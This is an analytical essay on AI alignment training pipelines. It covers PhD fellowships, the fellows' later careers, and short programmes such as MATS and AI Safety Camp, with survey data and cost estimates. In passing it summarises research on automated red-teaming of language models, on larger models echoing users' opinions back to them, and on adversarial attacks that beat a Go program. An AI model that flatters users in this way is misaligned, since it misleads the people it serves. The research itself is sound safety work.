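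The main difference was that the Future of Life Institute defined the research it would fund more narrowly. Its *Technical PhD Fellowships* defines eligible research as work that analyses how AI could cause an existential catastrophe, or technical work that could make that risk extremely small. Work that makes AI systems more capable counts only if it is part of a coherent plan to reduce existential risk. Under this definition, several of Open Philanthropy's earlier fellows would have needed a different proposal. The institute would lose some talented students from outside the field, but it could be more confident about what it was paying for.

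The current terms also restrict what fellows do afterwards. Before accepting, each fellow must confirm a pledge to give up half of their gross pay, including stock and bonuses, if they join certain companies within two years of finishing. The money goes to a charity that the fellow and the institute agree on. The pledge covers companies that are racing to build AGI or something more powerful and are not pushing for strong, binding regulation, and the institute names Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. It applies even to jobs on a safety team, because the institute thinks such a move is bad for humanity overall. Open Philanthropy's fellowship had no comparable rule. The pledge discourages people the institute trained from taking some of the most obvious alignment jobs, which makes sense only if the institute is right about the companies.

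Later classes were much smaller. In October 2026, the institute listed two PhD fellows for each of 2023, 2024 and 2025, and three for 2026, bringing the total to 17. (In August, the Future of Life Institute still listed one of the 2026 fellows, Yawen Duan, under 2023.) After Open Philanthropy's pause, the number of new PhD students funded by the two fellowships fell from 14 in 2022 to two or three a year.

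The number of new fellows may next fall to zero, because the Future of Life Institute will take no applications in autumn 2026 for any of its fellowships, which include postdoctoral awards and PhD awards on US–China AI governance. Staff wrote that they wanted to reassess the programme's direction and had no timeline to share. They did not mention forecasts of when AI will arrive.

### PhD funding in 2025 and 2026

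Students can still find money elsewhere, although it may not be for alignment. The Cooperative AI Foundation, a British charity, ran the second round of its PhD fellowship for 2026, with a deadline in November 2025. It offers the strongest candidates up to $40,000 a year in living costs for at most three years, and tops up existing stipends to that level. Fellows can also get money for conferences and computing, according to *PhD Fellowship, Cooperative AI (2026)*. But the foundation funds research on how several AI systems, or several people and an AI system, can cooperate. It generally excludes work on aligning one AI system with one person, which rules out much of what an alignment student would want to do.

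Coefficient Giving's own support now comes mainly through a general programme for people starting or changing careers. *Career development and transition funding* lists examples of applicants the programme would consider, including a final-year undergraduate who wants to do a PhD in machine learning to help reduce the risks from advanced AI. Applications are open all year, and staff try to decide within six weeks. Applicants write a proposal and a personal statement of up to 250 words each, whereas fellowship applicants had to write two pages on research. Since May 2026, staff have reviewed some applications jointly with BlueDot Impact, which makes similar grants.

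The programme has no annual classes or fixed number of places, and it also funds much shorter plans, such as a few months of independent study. Of the four past recipients whom Coefficient Giving profiles, only Cecil Abungu received money for a PhD, and his is on law and AI. Coefficient Giving selected these four examples, so they don't show how many machine learning PhDs the programme supports. In summer 2026, Coefficient Giving was also paying for a PhD place at Cambridge on the safety of large language models, so it had not stopped funding doctoral training in the subject.

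The fellowship welcomed students who had other funding, but the career programme may turn down promising applicants who can get equivalent support elsewhere. This should make each grant more likely to change what its recipient does.

The rules for leaving early are also clearer. Under a policy that Open Philanthropy wrote for these grants before it changed its name, a student who finishes or abandons a degree early normally returns a share of the money for the remaining time, as far as the university allows. Someone who leaves a PhD after two years for an alignment job would therefore return only the unused money. This is sensible when neither the student nor the funder knows whether there will be time to finish.

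## What did the Open Philanthropy fellows go on to do?

The case for Open Philanthropy's broad early classes relied on some fellows taking up alignment. Of the 18 fellows whose later careers are reasonably clear, only one seems to have moved much closer to it. Most of the others continued the research they were doing when Open Philanthropy chose them. A few were already working on alignment, and others were working on robotics, poker or how people learn language.

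### Sorting the careers

The count below covers the 41 people whom Open Philanthropy profiled and groups them by the main subject of their latest known job rather than by employer, because people at a company such as OpenAI do very different things. The first category is work on alignment or on other catastrophic risks from AI. "Related work" means robustness, interpretability, fairness and the effects of algorithms on society, which can help with alignment but which many people study for other reasons. "General AI" covers the rest of the field, including robotics and commercial products, and "other" is work outside AI.

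For 13 fellows, the evidence is a web page, usually from 2026, by the fellow, an employer, a funder or a former supervisor. For five more (Dan Hendrycks, Ethan Perez, Collin Burns, Adam Gleave and Aidan Gomez), the evidence is of the job they publicly held by the end of 2023, and they may have moved since. The other 23 are unknown because they have not been checked, and most are probably easy to find.

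| Class | Profiles | Alignment or catastrophic risk | Related work | General AI | Other | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 7 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 2019 | 8 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 2020 | 10 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| 2021 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 2022 | 11 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| All | 41 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 1 | 23 |

None of the 18 is still studying, so the table has no column for that. Some of the fellows from 2021 and 2022 whose outcomes are unknown are probably still students.

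Across the whole programme, between 12% (5 of 41) and 68% (28 of 41) of fellows work on alignment. The share is very likely above the minimum, since many students in the 2022 class already described their work as alignment. But the five known cases from the last three classes are mostly people who became well known for alignment research, so they aren't representative of their classmates.

The first two classes are much better covered, with careers known for 13 of their 15 fellows. None of those 13 has alignment as a main subject. Even if both of the other fellows did, the share of the 15 would be 13%.

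Those two unknowns are Pratyusha Kalluri and Smitha Milli. Kalluri researches and writes about how AI shifts power, according to Paul & Daisy Soros Fellowships' *About Pratyusha Kalluri*, but her employer is unclear. Milli had proposed the most alignment-focused research of anyone in the first two classes.

A few of the placements are debatable. Andrew Ilyas, a 2019 fellow, is under related work because he studies how to predict what AI models will do. Asked why he cares about existential safety in the Future of Life Institute's *Andrew Ilyas*, he calls this predictability fundamental to AI having a good long-term effect on humanity. Someone who gave more weight to his stated purpose would move him to the first column.

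### The first two classes produced professors

At least six of the first 15 fellows (40%) now have academic posts in which they can lead a research group, which is a high rate for any PhD programme. People who could lead groups were also what the training pipeline produced least. But the new professors mostly supervise work on subjects other than alignment.

Lydia Liu joined Princeton in 2024, two years after her PhD, and studies the theory of algorithmic decisions and their effect on people's welfare, according to Princeton University's *Lydia Liu*. Siddharth Karamcheti works on robots that collaborate with people. He received his PhD in 2025, six years after he started, according to Georgia Tech's *Siddharth Karamcheti*. Both are doing roughly what they proposed in 2019.

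Aditi Raghunathan is closer to what an alignment funder would want. She started her PhD at Stanford in 2016 and was in her second year when Open Philanthropy chose her. A few months earlier, she had published a paper with Jacob Steinhardt and her supervisor, Percy Liang, on defending image classifiers. People can often fool a classifier by changing an image too slightly for anyone to notice. The paper's method trains a small network together with a certificate, a mathematical guarantee that no change below a given size can push the error on an image above a certain level. She was therefore doing productive research within two years of starting her PhD, before the fellowship could have helped.

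Aditi Raghunathan finished her PhD in 2021, won Stanford's prize for the best computer science thesis, and went to Berkeley as a postdoctoral researcher. Schmidt Sciences' *Aditi Raghunathan* describes her as an assistant professor at Carnegie Mellon who wants to build robust systems with guarantees in the real world. Open Philanthropy later helped to fund her research group, alongside Apple, Google and Schmidt Futures, according to ICLR's *Aditi Raghunathan*. Open Philanthropy evidently still liked her work, although its judgement isn't independent because it had already funded her.

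Ilyas began his PhD at MIT in autumn 2018, at the same time as the imaginary student followed in this history. By August 2026 he was a professor at Carnegie Mellon, which puts him at the early end of the 2026 to 2029 range for becoming a research lead. If he took on a first PhD student this autumn and she needed the median 5.7 years, she would graduate in 2032. Max Simchowitz, another 2019 fellow, took longer. He lists a PhD at Berkeley from 2015 to 2021, then three years at MIT and a short fellowship, before he started at Carnegie Mellon in January 2025.

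Chris Maddison started his doctorate at Oxford in 2016, finished in 2020 and became an assistant professor in Toronto the same year. Few students could do this in four years. Maddison already had a master's degree under Geoffrey Hinton and had been a founding member of AlphaGo, the DeepMind project that built a champion Go program.

Maddison's group also provides the only evidence so far of a second generation. He and David Duvenaud supervised the PhD of Dami Choi, a 2020 fellow. When Open Philanthropy chose her, she wanted to make the training of neural networks faster, more reliable and easier to interpret. Maddison now lists her at Transluce, a non-profit that builds tools for understanding and overseeing AI systems. She is the only fellow who seems to have moved much closer to alignment.

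Another of Maddison's six former PhD students, Daniel Johnson, also works at Transluce. The other four went to companies (Huawei, Isomorphic Labs, Magic AI and Thinking Machines). Two out of six is encouraging, given that Maddison himself studies how the structure of data leads AI systems to acquire their abilities. It also suggests that a supervisor doesn't have to be an alignment researcher to train one. But Duvenaud co-supervised Choi, and six people is a tiny sample.

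Ruth Fong also went into teaching. According to Princeton University's *Ruth Fong*, she joined the university's teaching faculty in 2021, a year after her doctorate. She teaches introductory courses and still researches ways to understand trained models.

### Interpretability, safe robots and the brain

Some of the related work is outside universities. Julius Adebayo finished his PhD at MIT in 2022 and co-founded Guide Labs, a company that builds AI models people can inspect. In 2018, before he became a fellow, he and his colleagues tested popular methods of highlighting which parts of an image a classifier relied on. When they replaced the classifier's learned weights with random numbers, some of the methods still produced much the same picture, so those pictures could not have shown what the classifier had learnt.

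Adebayo (2024) later argued more broadly, in *Interpretable Intelligence*, that taking trained models apart has produced plausible-looking explanations but no reliable way to steer the systems, and that developers should make models understandable from the start. The company has since released a language model built this way. According to a TechCrunch report quoted by MIT News, every piece of text the model produces can be traced back to its training data. If this approach worked for the most capable models, it would matter a lot for alignment, and Adebayo could reasonably be placed in the first column.

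Felix Berkenkamp continued to work on safe learning, his original subject. By 2024 he was a research scientist at the German engineering company Bosch, according to Bosch's *Felix Berkenkamp*.

Jon Gauthier is the only fellow known to have left AI. When Open Philanthropy chose him, he announced that they would collaborate on more interpretable and robust language systems and discuss the short- and long-term risks of AI. He did some work along these lines during his PhD. In 2020 he helped to build SyntaxGym, an online platform for testing whether language models have learnt particular rules of grammar. In 2023 he co-wrote a prize-winning paper which found that such tests can give different results when other sentences are placed before the test sentence. He then joined a neuroscience laboratory in San Francisco, where he uses language models to explain brain activity, so counting fellows by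 their latest job does not credit the programme with his earlier papers.

### Four fellows who were already doing alignment research

Hendrycks was a second-year student at Berkeley when he became a fellow in May 2020, and had been publishing since he was an undergraduate. In 2016 he and Kevin Gimpel described a simple way to detect when a neural network's input is unlike its training data, a central problem in reliability. Other researchers adopted their method as the baseline for judging new ones.

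Within four months of his selection, he and his colleagues released two sets of test questions. ETHICS measures how well a language model can predict ordinary moral judgements, and Massive Multitask Language Understanding covers 57 subjects from law to physics. Both were probably well under way before the first payment. In 2022 he finished his PhD and co-founded the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco. He went from starting a PhD to running an organisation in about four years, roughly half the time Ilyas took to become a professor.

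The 57-subject test became a standard way to measure language models, but companies mostly used it to show how capable their models were. Wide use of a fellow's work is poor evidence of progress in alignment if people use it for something else.

Perez was selected in 2020. Less than two years later, while working with DeepMind, he was the lead author of a paper on finding a language model's failures automatically. One model writes a large number of questions, the model under test answers them, and a third program picks out the offensive or harmful answers. Developers can then look for patterns in the failures. Generating questions this way is much cheaper than paying people to think of them all. Perez finished his PhD in 2022 and joined Anthropic, where he led a study in which models wrote the tests themselves. One finding was that larger models were more likely to repeat a user's opinions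 back to them.

Burns was about to start his PhD when Open Philanthropy chose him in 2021. He had already co-authored both of Hendrycks's test sets as an undergraduate at Columbia. In December 2022, a year and a half into the degree, he published a method for finding out what a language model represents as true without telling it any correct answers.

The method starts from a question with a yes-or-no answer and turns it into two statements, one for each answer. A small program called a probe reads the model's internal state for each statement and assigns it a probability of being true. If we call these probabilities p and q, training adjusts the probe to make this quantity as small as possible:

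(p − (1 − q))² + min(p, q)²

The first part is zero when p and q add up to one, as they should for a statement and its opposite. The second part stops the probe from assigning everything a probability of 50%. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 score 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 score 0.25. Nobody has to label any statement as true, so in principle the method could work on questions that people can't check.

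The method has a serious weakness, however, because the probe may detect something other than truth that also differs between a statement and its opposite. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind demonstrated this a year later. By then Burns had left Berkeley for OpenAI, where he led a study of whether a weak model can usefully supervise a stronger one.

Gleave was already in the fifth year of his PhD when he became a fellow in April 2022. His profile listed finished work, including a demonstration that a game-playing system could make its opponent fail by acting almost at random rather than by playing well. He had also developed a method for comparing two reward functions, the formulas that score a system's behaviour, without first training a system on each. He was now checking whether systems that play better than any human have the same kind of weakness. That November, he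 and his colleagues published an attack that beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, even though amateurs could beat the attacking program. Earlier that year he had finished his PhD and co-founded FAR AI, a non-profit alignment laboratory. The fellowship came too late to have trained him, though it may have made his last months at Berkeley easier.

### Fellows who made AI more capable

Noam Brown had worked on poker for at least three years before he became a fellow. In 2015, his team's program Claudico played 80,000 hands against four top professionals, as he recounted in *RL for LLMs*, a lecture for a Stanford course (Brown, 2026). Claudico lost by 9.1 big blinds per 100 hands (a big blind is the larger of the two bets that players must make before seeing their cards). Its successor, Libratus, beat the professionals, and Brown had also won a best-paper award by the time Open Philanthropy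 chose him.

TEDAI's *Noam Brown* describes what he did next. He built Pluribus, which beat professionals at multiplayer poker, and then at Meta he helped develop CICERO, which played the strategy game Diplomacy about as well as people do. He moved to OpenAI and worked on o1, a model that reasons for longer before it answers, which he and two colleagues discussed in Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*. In his lecture, he explained that this mattered because there was a lot of room to spend more on each answer. Companies were already spending heavily on training, but a ChatGPT answer without reasoning cost less than a cent to produce. He was still at OpenAI in July 2026, when The Information pictured him as one of the company's researchers.

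Reasoning models made AI considerably more capable, and if anything they left alignment researchers with less time. Brown might well have done the same work without the fellowship, so it would be unfair to blame Open Philanthropy for it. But then Open Philanthropy can't take credit for Hendrycks's work either, unless there is some reason to think the fellowship affected him more.

Two years before Gomez became a fellow, he and seven others wrote the paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's large language models. In 2019, the year he was selected, he co-founded Cohere, which sells language models to businesses. Michael Janner had not yet started his PhD when Open Philanthropy chose him in 2018. By 2025, he was working at OpenAI on large language models, reinforcement learning and ChatGPT.

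Open Philanthropy might have hoped that such people would make their companies more careful. They may have done so, but their job titles aren't evidence of it. Showing it would require an example of something a fellow did differently because of the programme, and neither Brown's lecture nor Janner's account of his work contains one.

### Who left the PhD early?

Burns is the only one of the 18 fellows who clearly left without finishing the doctorate. Gomez took on a second job by starting a company during his doctorate, which is different from leaving.

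Most of the others took the usual time. Ten of the 13 fellows with recent web pages have a confirmed PhD, and the other three show no sign of having dropped out. The dates are clear enough to measure four American PhDs. Raghunathan took about five years, and Simchowitz, Karamcheti and Gauthier took about six each. Their average of 5.75 years is almost exactly the national median for computer science, although Gauthier's degree was in cognitive science. Generous funding and excellent supervisors don't seem to have shortened the degree.

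The known cases give a biased picture of leaving the PhD early, because most come from the first two classes. Those students were in their first years when few people expected AI to advance so quickly. Fellows who started in 2021 or 2022 had much more reason to leave, but the careers of 14 of those 16 fellows are still unknown.

### Who had done useful alignment research by the end of 2022?

By the end of 2022, at least five fellows had each helped write an alignment paper that other people had built on in work the fellow had no part in. This is a better test of whether the programme brought early benefits than the fellows' latest jobs.

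Perez passes because DeepMind used his idea of searching for failures automatically when it tested its chatbot Sparrow later in 2022. Hendrycks passes because researchers at the Allen Institute for AI used ETHICS in 2021 to build a system that makes moral judgements. Gleave passes because a group at the Toyota Research Institute extended his method for comparing reward functions.

Milli co-authored *Inverse Reward Design* earlier, in 2017, the year she started her PhD. It proposes that a system should treat the goal its designer wrote down as evidence of what the designer wanted in the situations they had in mind. The system should be cautious in new situations, because the designer may not have thought about them. A group that included Gleave extended the method the following year.

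The fifth, Lauro Langosco of the 2022 class, was the lead author of a 2021 paper about a program trained on a video game in which a coin always lay at the far right of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the program often ran past it to the right-hand end. It still played skilfully but had learnt the wrong goal. Researchers at DeepMind published more examples of this problem in 2022.

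Burns's method for finding what a model represents as true appeared too late to count, but his work on ETHICS would qualify him under a looser rule. The count of five is a minimum because many fellows' careers and publications were not checked.

When the fellows did their qualifying work matters more than how many of them qualify. Milli, Gleave and Langosco had all published theirs before they became fellows, and Hendrycks published his three months after becoming one. Only Perez clearly produced his during the fellowship. Counting robustness and interpretability work would add at least five more fellows (Adebayo, Berkenkamp, Fong, Ilyas and Raghunathan), but each had also published influential work before selection or in the same month.

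Dewey had argued that PhD students were a quick way to get experts because they already had the skills. He was right about the people his programme chose. Within two years of starting a PhD, several were doing work that others used, and some were doing it earlier. This is good evidence that PhD students can produce useful results well before they finish their degrees, but much weaker evidence that the fellowship produced those results, since most of them came before the fellowship.

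### Did the fellowship make the difference?

Students chosen this selectively would probably have done well without the funder's money. Several also had other prestigious funding. Raghunathan held a Google PhD fellowship, Liu had one from Microsoft, and Fong went to Oxford on a Rhodes scholarship.

Comparing each fellow's profile with their latest job avoids part of this problem, because talent alone doesn't explain a change of subject. Of the five fellows in the alignment column, all but Choi had proposed work close to alignment when they applied. Nearly all the others stayed close to their original subjects or moved towards commercial AI. The programme therefore doesn't seem to have moved many machine learning students into alignment, at least among those whose careers are known.

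This comparison can still miss some effects. A student who wanted to work on alignment might have moved to a more fashionable subject without the fellowship. If the money kept her in alignment, her later job would match her profile, and the comparison would show no effect. The gatherings may also have helped people find collaborators, although some of the most productive partnerships began before the fellowship. Hendrycks and Burns, for example, were working together before Burns became a fellow.

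The best available test would be to compare what the 41 fellows are doing now with what the 41 rejected applicants who came closest to getting in are doing. Open Philanthropy had hundreds of applications, with research statements and letters of recommendation, and presumably some record of who came close. The two groups would have had similar ability and interest in the subject, so a difference in how many took up alignment would be much easier to credit to the fellowship.

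But even this test could detect only a large effect. If 30% of the near-misses now work on alignment, chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to 20 percentage points in either direction between two groups of 41. The comparison would probably miss an increase from 30% to 40% caused by the fellowship. That increase would mean about four extra alignment researchers for $8.7 million, or a little over $2 million each. Funders would disagree about whether that is a bargain, but the cost per extra researcher is the right number for them to debate.

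Open Philanthropy could take a simpler approach and ask the applicants it narrowly rejected what they did in the following year. If most began the same PhD with the same supervisor using other funding, the fellowship mainly replaced that funding. If many took jobs in industry or gave up on alignment, the fellowship probably mattered. The answers would be imperfect evidence, since some of these people later got money from the Future of Life Institute or Open Philanthropy's other programmes, but they would still be better than a count of successful fellows.

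### The broad mandate

Open Philanthropy never added later results to its class announcements, and any fuller evaluation it made is not well known. Outside reviewers also had trouble assessing this kind of grant. The pseudonymous writer Larks published a long review of alignment research every December from 2016 to 2021 to help donors choose between organisations. He discussed the year's papers mostly by the organisation that produced them. This works well for an institute with its own staff, but a fellow at Stanford publishes as a Stanford student, so grouping papers this way makes it easy to overlook who funded her.

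Most of the fellows weren't alignment researchers and most didn't become them, so Open Philanthropy can be criticised for spending its alignment budget on them. Its announcements partly answer this criticism. Every year, the staff wrote that fellows had a "broad mandate" to work out which research was most valuable and then to act however they thought would most improve the outcome. On these terms, Liu's work on welfare and Kalluri's work are both legitimate results, even though Kalluri sees AI as serving projects that concentrate power and would probably not choose the same priorities as her funder. Nobody knew in 2018 which research would matter, and Open Philanthropy admitted it wasn't expert, so it had some reason to leave the choice to the students.

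Hardly anything a fellow did could count as a failure under such a mandate. But Open Philanthropy also said in the same announcements that it had looked for students who wanted to build their research around the large effects AI might have in the long run. It is fair to judge the programme by this narrower standard, and on present evidence only a minority of the first two classes meet it.

The 2022 class will probably do much better, because so many of its members had committed to alignment before they applied. This will also make it even harder to tell what the money changed. A student like Gleave, in his fifth year, was a very safe choice but also the least likely to need persuading to work on alignment.

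## How quickly did the shorter training programmes produce researchers?

While some funders were paying for PhDs, other organisations trained people in alignment for a few weeks or months. Some participants had a research job within half a year. But many arrived with a doctorate or partway through one, so the programme was only the last step in much longer training.

| Programme | First run | Length | Participants | Relation to a PhD |
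|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI Summer Fellows Program | 2015 | 3 weeks, later about 2 | just over 20 in 2018 | Separate: partly a way for MIRI to find staff |
| Internships at the Center for Human-Compatible AI | 2017 | about 12 weeks | 13 named interns in 2021 | Mostly for PhD students, or a step towards a PhD |
| AI Safety Camp | 2018 | 10 days after 6 weeks' preparation, later about 4 months | 21 in 2018, 130 in early 2024 | A first try at research |
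| AGI Safety Fundamentals | 2021 | about 2 months, part-time | 342 admitted in 2022 | An introduction before any research training |
| MATS (at first SERI MATS) | winter 2021–22 | 2 to 3 months | about 157 in the first four cohorts | Either: some went straight to jobs, others back to a PhD |

### What participants did all day

MIRI ran its first Summer Fellows Program with the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a non-profit that teaches reasoning skills. It was a last-minute idea, and the organisers went ahead only once they were confident of finding at least 14 good participants. CFAR and MIRI planned for slightly more than 20 participants in 2018. MIRI (2019) described the fifth programme as a two-week retreat for mathematicians and programmers in Bodega Bay, California. Participants took CFAR's classes, studied the main disagreements among alignment researchers and spent several days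 on open problems with MIRI's staff.

MIRI also used these events to recruit. Its *2015 in review* (2016) credits that summer's programme and six workshops with two job offers. One was to Scott Garrabrant, who started in December, about five months after the programme. But MIRI's *Final fundraiser day* (2015) shows that he was just finishing a mathematics PhD at the University of California, Los Angeles, so he had already spent years learning to do research.

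The internships at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI, then abbreviated CHCAI) were openly aimed at such people. According to CHCAI and MIRI's call for applications, *CHCAI MIRI research internship in AI safety*, interns proposed their own research problem and usually stayed for twelve weeks. Supervisors would advise them but not teach them the material. The organisers expected most successful applicants to have a PhD or be working on one, but exceptional undergraduates and master's students could also get in.

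CHAI got around the shortage of professors by having its PhD students mentor interns, which they can do years before they could run their own research groups. Each intern had one of these students as a mentor from the start of the project to publication, according to CHAI's *Congradulations to our 2017/2018 Intern Cohorts* (2019).

Some interns went on to PhDs. CHAI (2021) named 13 interns in what was then its largest cohort. Two of them, Lauro Langosco and Erik Jenner, became Open Philanthropy fellows the following year, and a third, Yawen Duan, is one of the Future of Life Institute's PhD fellows for 2026.

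AI Safety Camp needed even less of senior researchers' time. Linda Linsefors, who had the idea, and a co-author described the first camp a month after it took place in Gran Canaria in April 2018. The organisers accepted 25 of 32 applicants, and 21 came. The camp had no teachers, and the participants formed five teams around topics they had suggested. They prepared online for about six weeks, then spent most of ten days on their projects, with breaks for presentations, sessions to help teams that were stuck, and a day off. The event cost €11,572, or about €550 per participant.

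AI Safety Camp's organisers wanted to turn people who already cared about alignment into active researchers, and did not plan to persuade others to care. Within a month, Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, had agreed to fund further work by one team, and at least two participants had changed their career plans. The camp later moved online and grew longer. By early 2024 it had 130 participants in 26 projects, but it was also warning donors that it might have to close.

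AGI Safety Fundamentals was a course rather than a research programme. Participants read set texts every week and discussed them in small groups with a facilitator. In 2022 the organisers admitted 342 of 450 applicants, at a cost of £440 each. They could teach so many people because facilitators didn't have to be experienced researchers, but they still struggled to find enough good facilitators.

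MATS, which began as a project of the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, is the closest of the five to a short apprenticeship. Participants work full-time on research under an experienced mentor and attend seminars, usually in a shared office. In a MATS survey of alumni, 72% said mentorship was the most valuable part of the programme or a significant part of its value, and 82% said the same of the other participants.

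The PIBBSS fellowship relied most deliberately on training its fellows already had. In 2022, it paired 20 fellows from fields such as neuroscience, physics and philosophy with 14 alignment mentors for twelve weeks. It wanted people with graduate-level research experience, and its organisers reported that the less experienced fellows had a harder time. The organisers judged that 6 to 10 of the 20 had made interesting progress.

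### Who answers an alumni survey?

Most figures on what participants did after the programmes come from the organisers, or from former participants who chose to answer surveys. People who have left the field have less reason to answer, and people who enjoyed a programme may give it too much credit. The organisers also selected people who already wanted to do alignment research, so participants' later success doesn't show that the training caused it. All the results below have at least one of these problems.

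Missing replies alone can make the share of alumni working on alignment very uncertain. In the first half of 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four cohorts, and 72 of them (46%) replied. About 35 of those who replied (49%) were working or interning on alignment or on AI control, which means keeping AI systems from doing harm even if they are misaligned. The share of all alumni would be 22% if none of the roughly 85 who did not reply were doing such work, and 76% if all of them were.

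The 2025 survey is harder to use. MATS got 123 replies from alumni who opted in, and its analysts warn that respondents were mostly the engaged and successful ones. In a table covering 106 of them, about 95% are listed at AI safety organisations and about 81% at frontier laboratories, the companies that build the most capable models. These groups might overlap, since a company's safety team could count as both, but the written summary lists the share at safety organisations as 50–80% or more, so the employment figures are not reliable.

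The summary and the tables are also inconsistent about how MATS helped people. According to the summary, alumni named connections and a stronger CV more often than skills. In the table, they mentioned better research or technical skills most often (32 mentions), followed by a stronger CV (30) and professional connections (24). The counts are too close to show whether MATS mainly trains people or mainly helps employers notice them.

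The studies of AI Safety Camp and AGI Safety Fundamentals both looked people up online, which avoids the problem of missing replies. However, people who are easy to find online may also be the more successful ones.

### Would they have joined the field anyway?

The camp's organisers commissioned Arb Research's *Impact assessment of AI Safety Camp*, by Sam Holton and Misha Yagudin. Only 24 people, about 10% of all participants, answered the survey, so Holton and Yagudin also traced the careers of 101 people who had attended the fourth, fifth and sixth camps. They looked for people who had published nothing on AI before the camp but published something afterwards, excluding the camp project and work that followed from it.

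They found 21. Excluding those who already had research experience in AI or a related field left 8 (7.9%) who had plausibly changed course because of the camp. Holton put the true rate at 5–10%, with 70% confidence. Four of the 24 survey respondents (17%) said the camp had been pivotal. If no other participant would have said so, that is 1.6% of all 249.

Arb Research was not fully independent of the camp. Holton and Yagudin disclosed that both of its directors had attended, and that the directors and the camp's organisers were invited to comment on the report before publication. One director, Gavin Leech, was also among the respondents who called the camp pivotal. He was by then doing a PhD in AI at Bristol, so the camp's typical success was someone partway through a doctorate.

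Publication is also weak evidence that someone has become a researcher. The organisers of the first AI Safety Camp recommended teams of at most four people, but by the tenth camp, a single project on how models process data that changes over time had 23 listed members. If a team that size publishes one paper, every member has a publication, but it is hard to know what most of them contributed.

The organisers of AGI Safety Fundamentals tried to find all 342 people from the 2022 course. They combined web searches with a survey in January 2024 and compared the results with the original applications. When the course started, 18 people (5%) were working on AI safety. Two years later, 123 (36%) were, most of them full-time.

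Of the 105 people who made up the increase, 85 had already said they wanted to work in the field. The organisers attributed most of the other 20 to the course, because these applicants had either planned a different career or had no plans. Twenty is about 6% of the class, which is close to the estimate for AI Safety Camp, even though the two programmes were very different. At £440 per student, the course cost about £7,500 for each of the 20.

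Arb Research's middle estimates for AI Safety Camp were $12,000 to $30,000 per additional researcher. These figures are far below the $218,000 that Open Philanthropy spent per fellow on average, but they aren't directly comparable, because the camp and the course introduced people to the field and somebody else usually paid for the rest of their training. Even so, introductions appear to be much cheaper than PhD fellowships as a way to bring in people who would not have come otherwise.

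The programmes may also help people who would have entered the field anyway to do so sooner. In the 2024 MATS survey, 14% of alumni said the programme had brought a publication forward by one to six months, and 10% said by more than six. 78% thought their publication would possibly or probably not have happened without MATS. But the most common type of publication was a post on the forum LessWrong, which 45% had written, so the 78% figure does not mean that most alumni would otherwise have produced no research.

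### Time to a first safety job

The 2024 survey is the best available evidence of how long MATS alumni take to find work in the field. The most recent group surveyed had finished in the second half of 2023, about six months earlier, and the earliest about two years earlier. Roughly half of those who replied had a job or internship in the field at the time of the survey. Some must have found one almost at once, and a few probably had one before they began MATS. A typical wait of about a year for those who get a safety job would fit these figures, but without job starting dates this is only a rough estimate.

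Another 29% were doing alignment research independently, which is usually less secure. One respondent had been applying for safety jobs for years and found short-term grants too stressful to continue.

First publications seem to take a similar time. In the 2025 survey, 12 of the 33 respondents from that summer's cohort (36%) had published something since MATS, compared with 22 of the 30 (73%) from the previous winter's cohort, about six months earlier. If the cohorts are otherwise similar, many projects that are unfinished when a cohort ends are published within the next six months.

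The student who began her PhD in autumn 2018 was in her fourth year when the 2022 class of AGI Safety Fundamentals met. A member of that class with no research experience could have taken the course, spent three months at MATS and been in a safety job by early 2024, shortly before the PhD student finished her degree. This route would have taken about two years, compared with nearly six for the PhD. But at most a minority of the class managed it, since 64% were not known to be working in the field after two years.

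Many people at MATS were also further along in their education than he was. Among respondents to the 2024 survey, 40% had a master's degree and 20% a PhD. Counting only the time from MATS to a job leaves out the years they had already spent at university, just as Garrabrant's five months left out his doctorate.

A few people without a doctorate became research leads quickly. After a joint workshop, CHAI (2018) listed Evan Hubinger among MIRI's summer interns. By 2024 he was leading a team at Anthropic without having done a PhD, and one MATS alumnus was about to pause a PhD to join the team. Hubinger went from intern to team leader in six years, about as long as the student in our example needed to finish her degree. He is an exceptional case, but Anthropic was growing fast and needed people to run teams.

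Recent MATS alumni may be taking longer to find work in the field. When recruiting for summer 2026, MATS reported that 80% of alumni who had finished before 2025 were working directly in AI safety or security. Its website now says that 75% of those who finished before 2026 work in "AI alignment, transparency, and security". If the older group is still at 80%, the share among 2025's graduates must be below 75%. Those graduates may need more time, but it is also possible that some older alumni have left the field or that MATS has changed whom it counts.

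### Why some fellows do a second fellowship

If a fellowship usually led straight to a job, few people would need another. Christopher Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* tests this using the LinkedIn profiles of 647 people who had attended, or were attending, at least one of nine fellowships that he thought could lead directly to a job. Some of these fellowships cover policy or journalism rather than technical research. Of the 647 people, 139 (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship. Eighty had done one before and 72 had done one after, including 13 who had done both.

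| Fellowship | Profiles | Did another before | Did another after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 218 | 15.1% | 6.9% |
| GovAI (AI governance) | 118 | 12.7% | 10.2% |
| ERA (technical and governance research) | 84 | 9.5% | 20.2% |
| Pivotal (technical and governance research) | 67 | 11.9% | 14.9% |
| Talos (European AI policy) | 62 | 17.7% | 19.4% |
| All nine | 647 | 12.4% | 11.1% |

Clay thought it inefficient that more than a tenth of fellows did another fellowship afterwards. One reader replied that a fellowship combines mentoring with money for changing careers, and that some people need six months of this instead of three. A fellow might also use a second programme to move to a better mentor or a harder problem.

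The MATS and ERA figures fit that explanation fairly well. People were twice as likely to do another fellowship before MATS as after it, while the reverse was true of ERA, as we would expect if some people use ERA to prepare for more competitive programmes. But Talos has high rates of other fellowships both before and after it, which looks more like people moving from one temporary place to the next than progressing to more competitive programmes.

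Other evidence suggests that jobs are scarce. In the 2024 MATS survey, 39% of alumni said job recommendations would help them. Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, has written that many of the people it turns away are very good researchers or engineers with no better option, and that organisations struggle to expand even when they have money. If he is right, more training places will mostly increase the number of people waiting for jobs until those organisations can hire and supervise more people.

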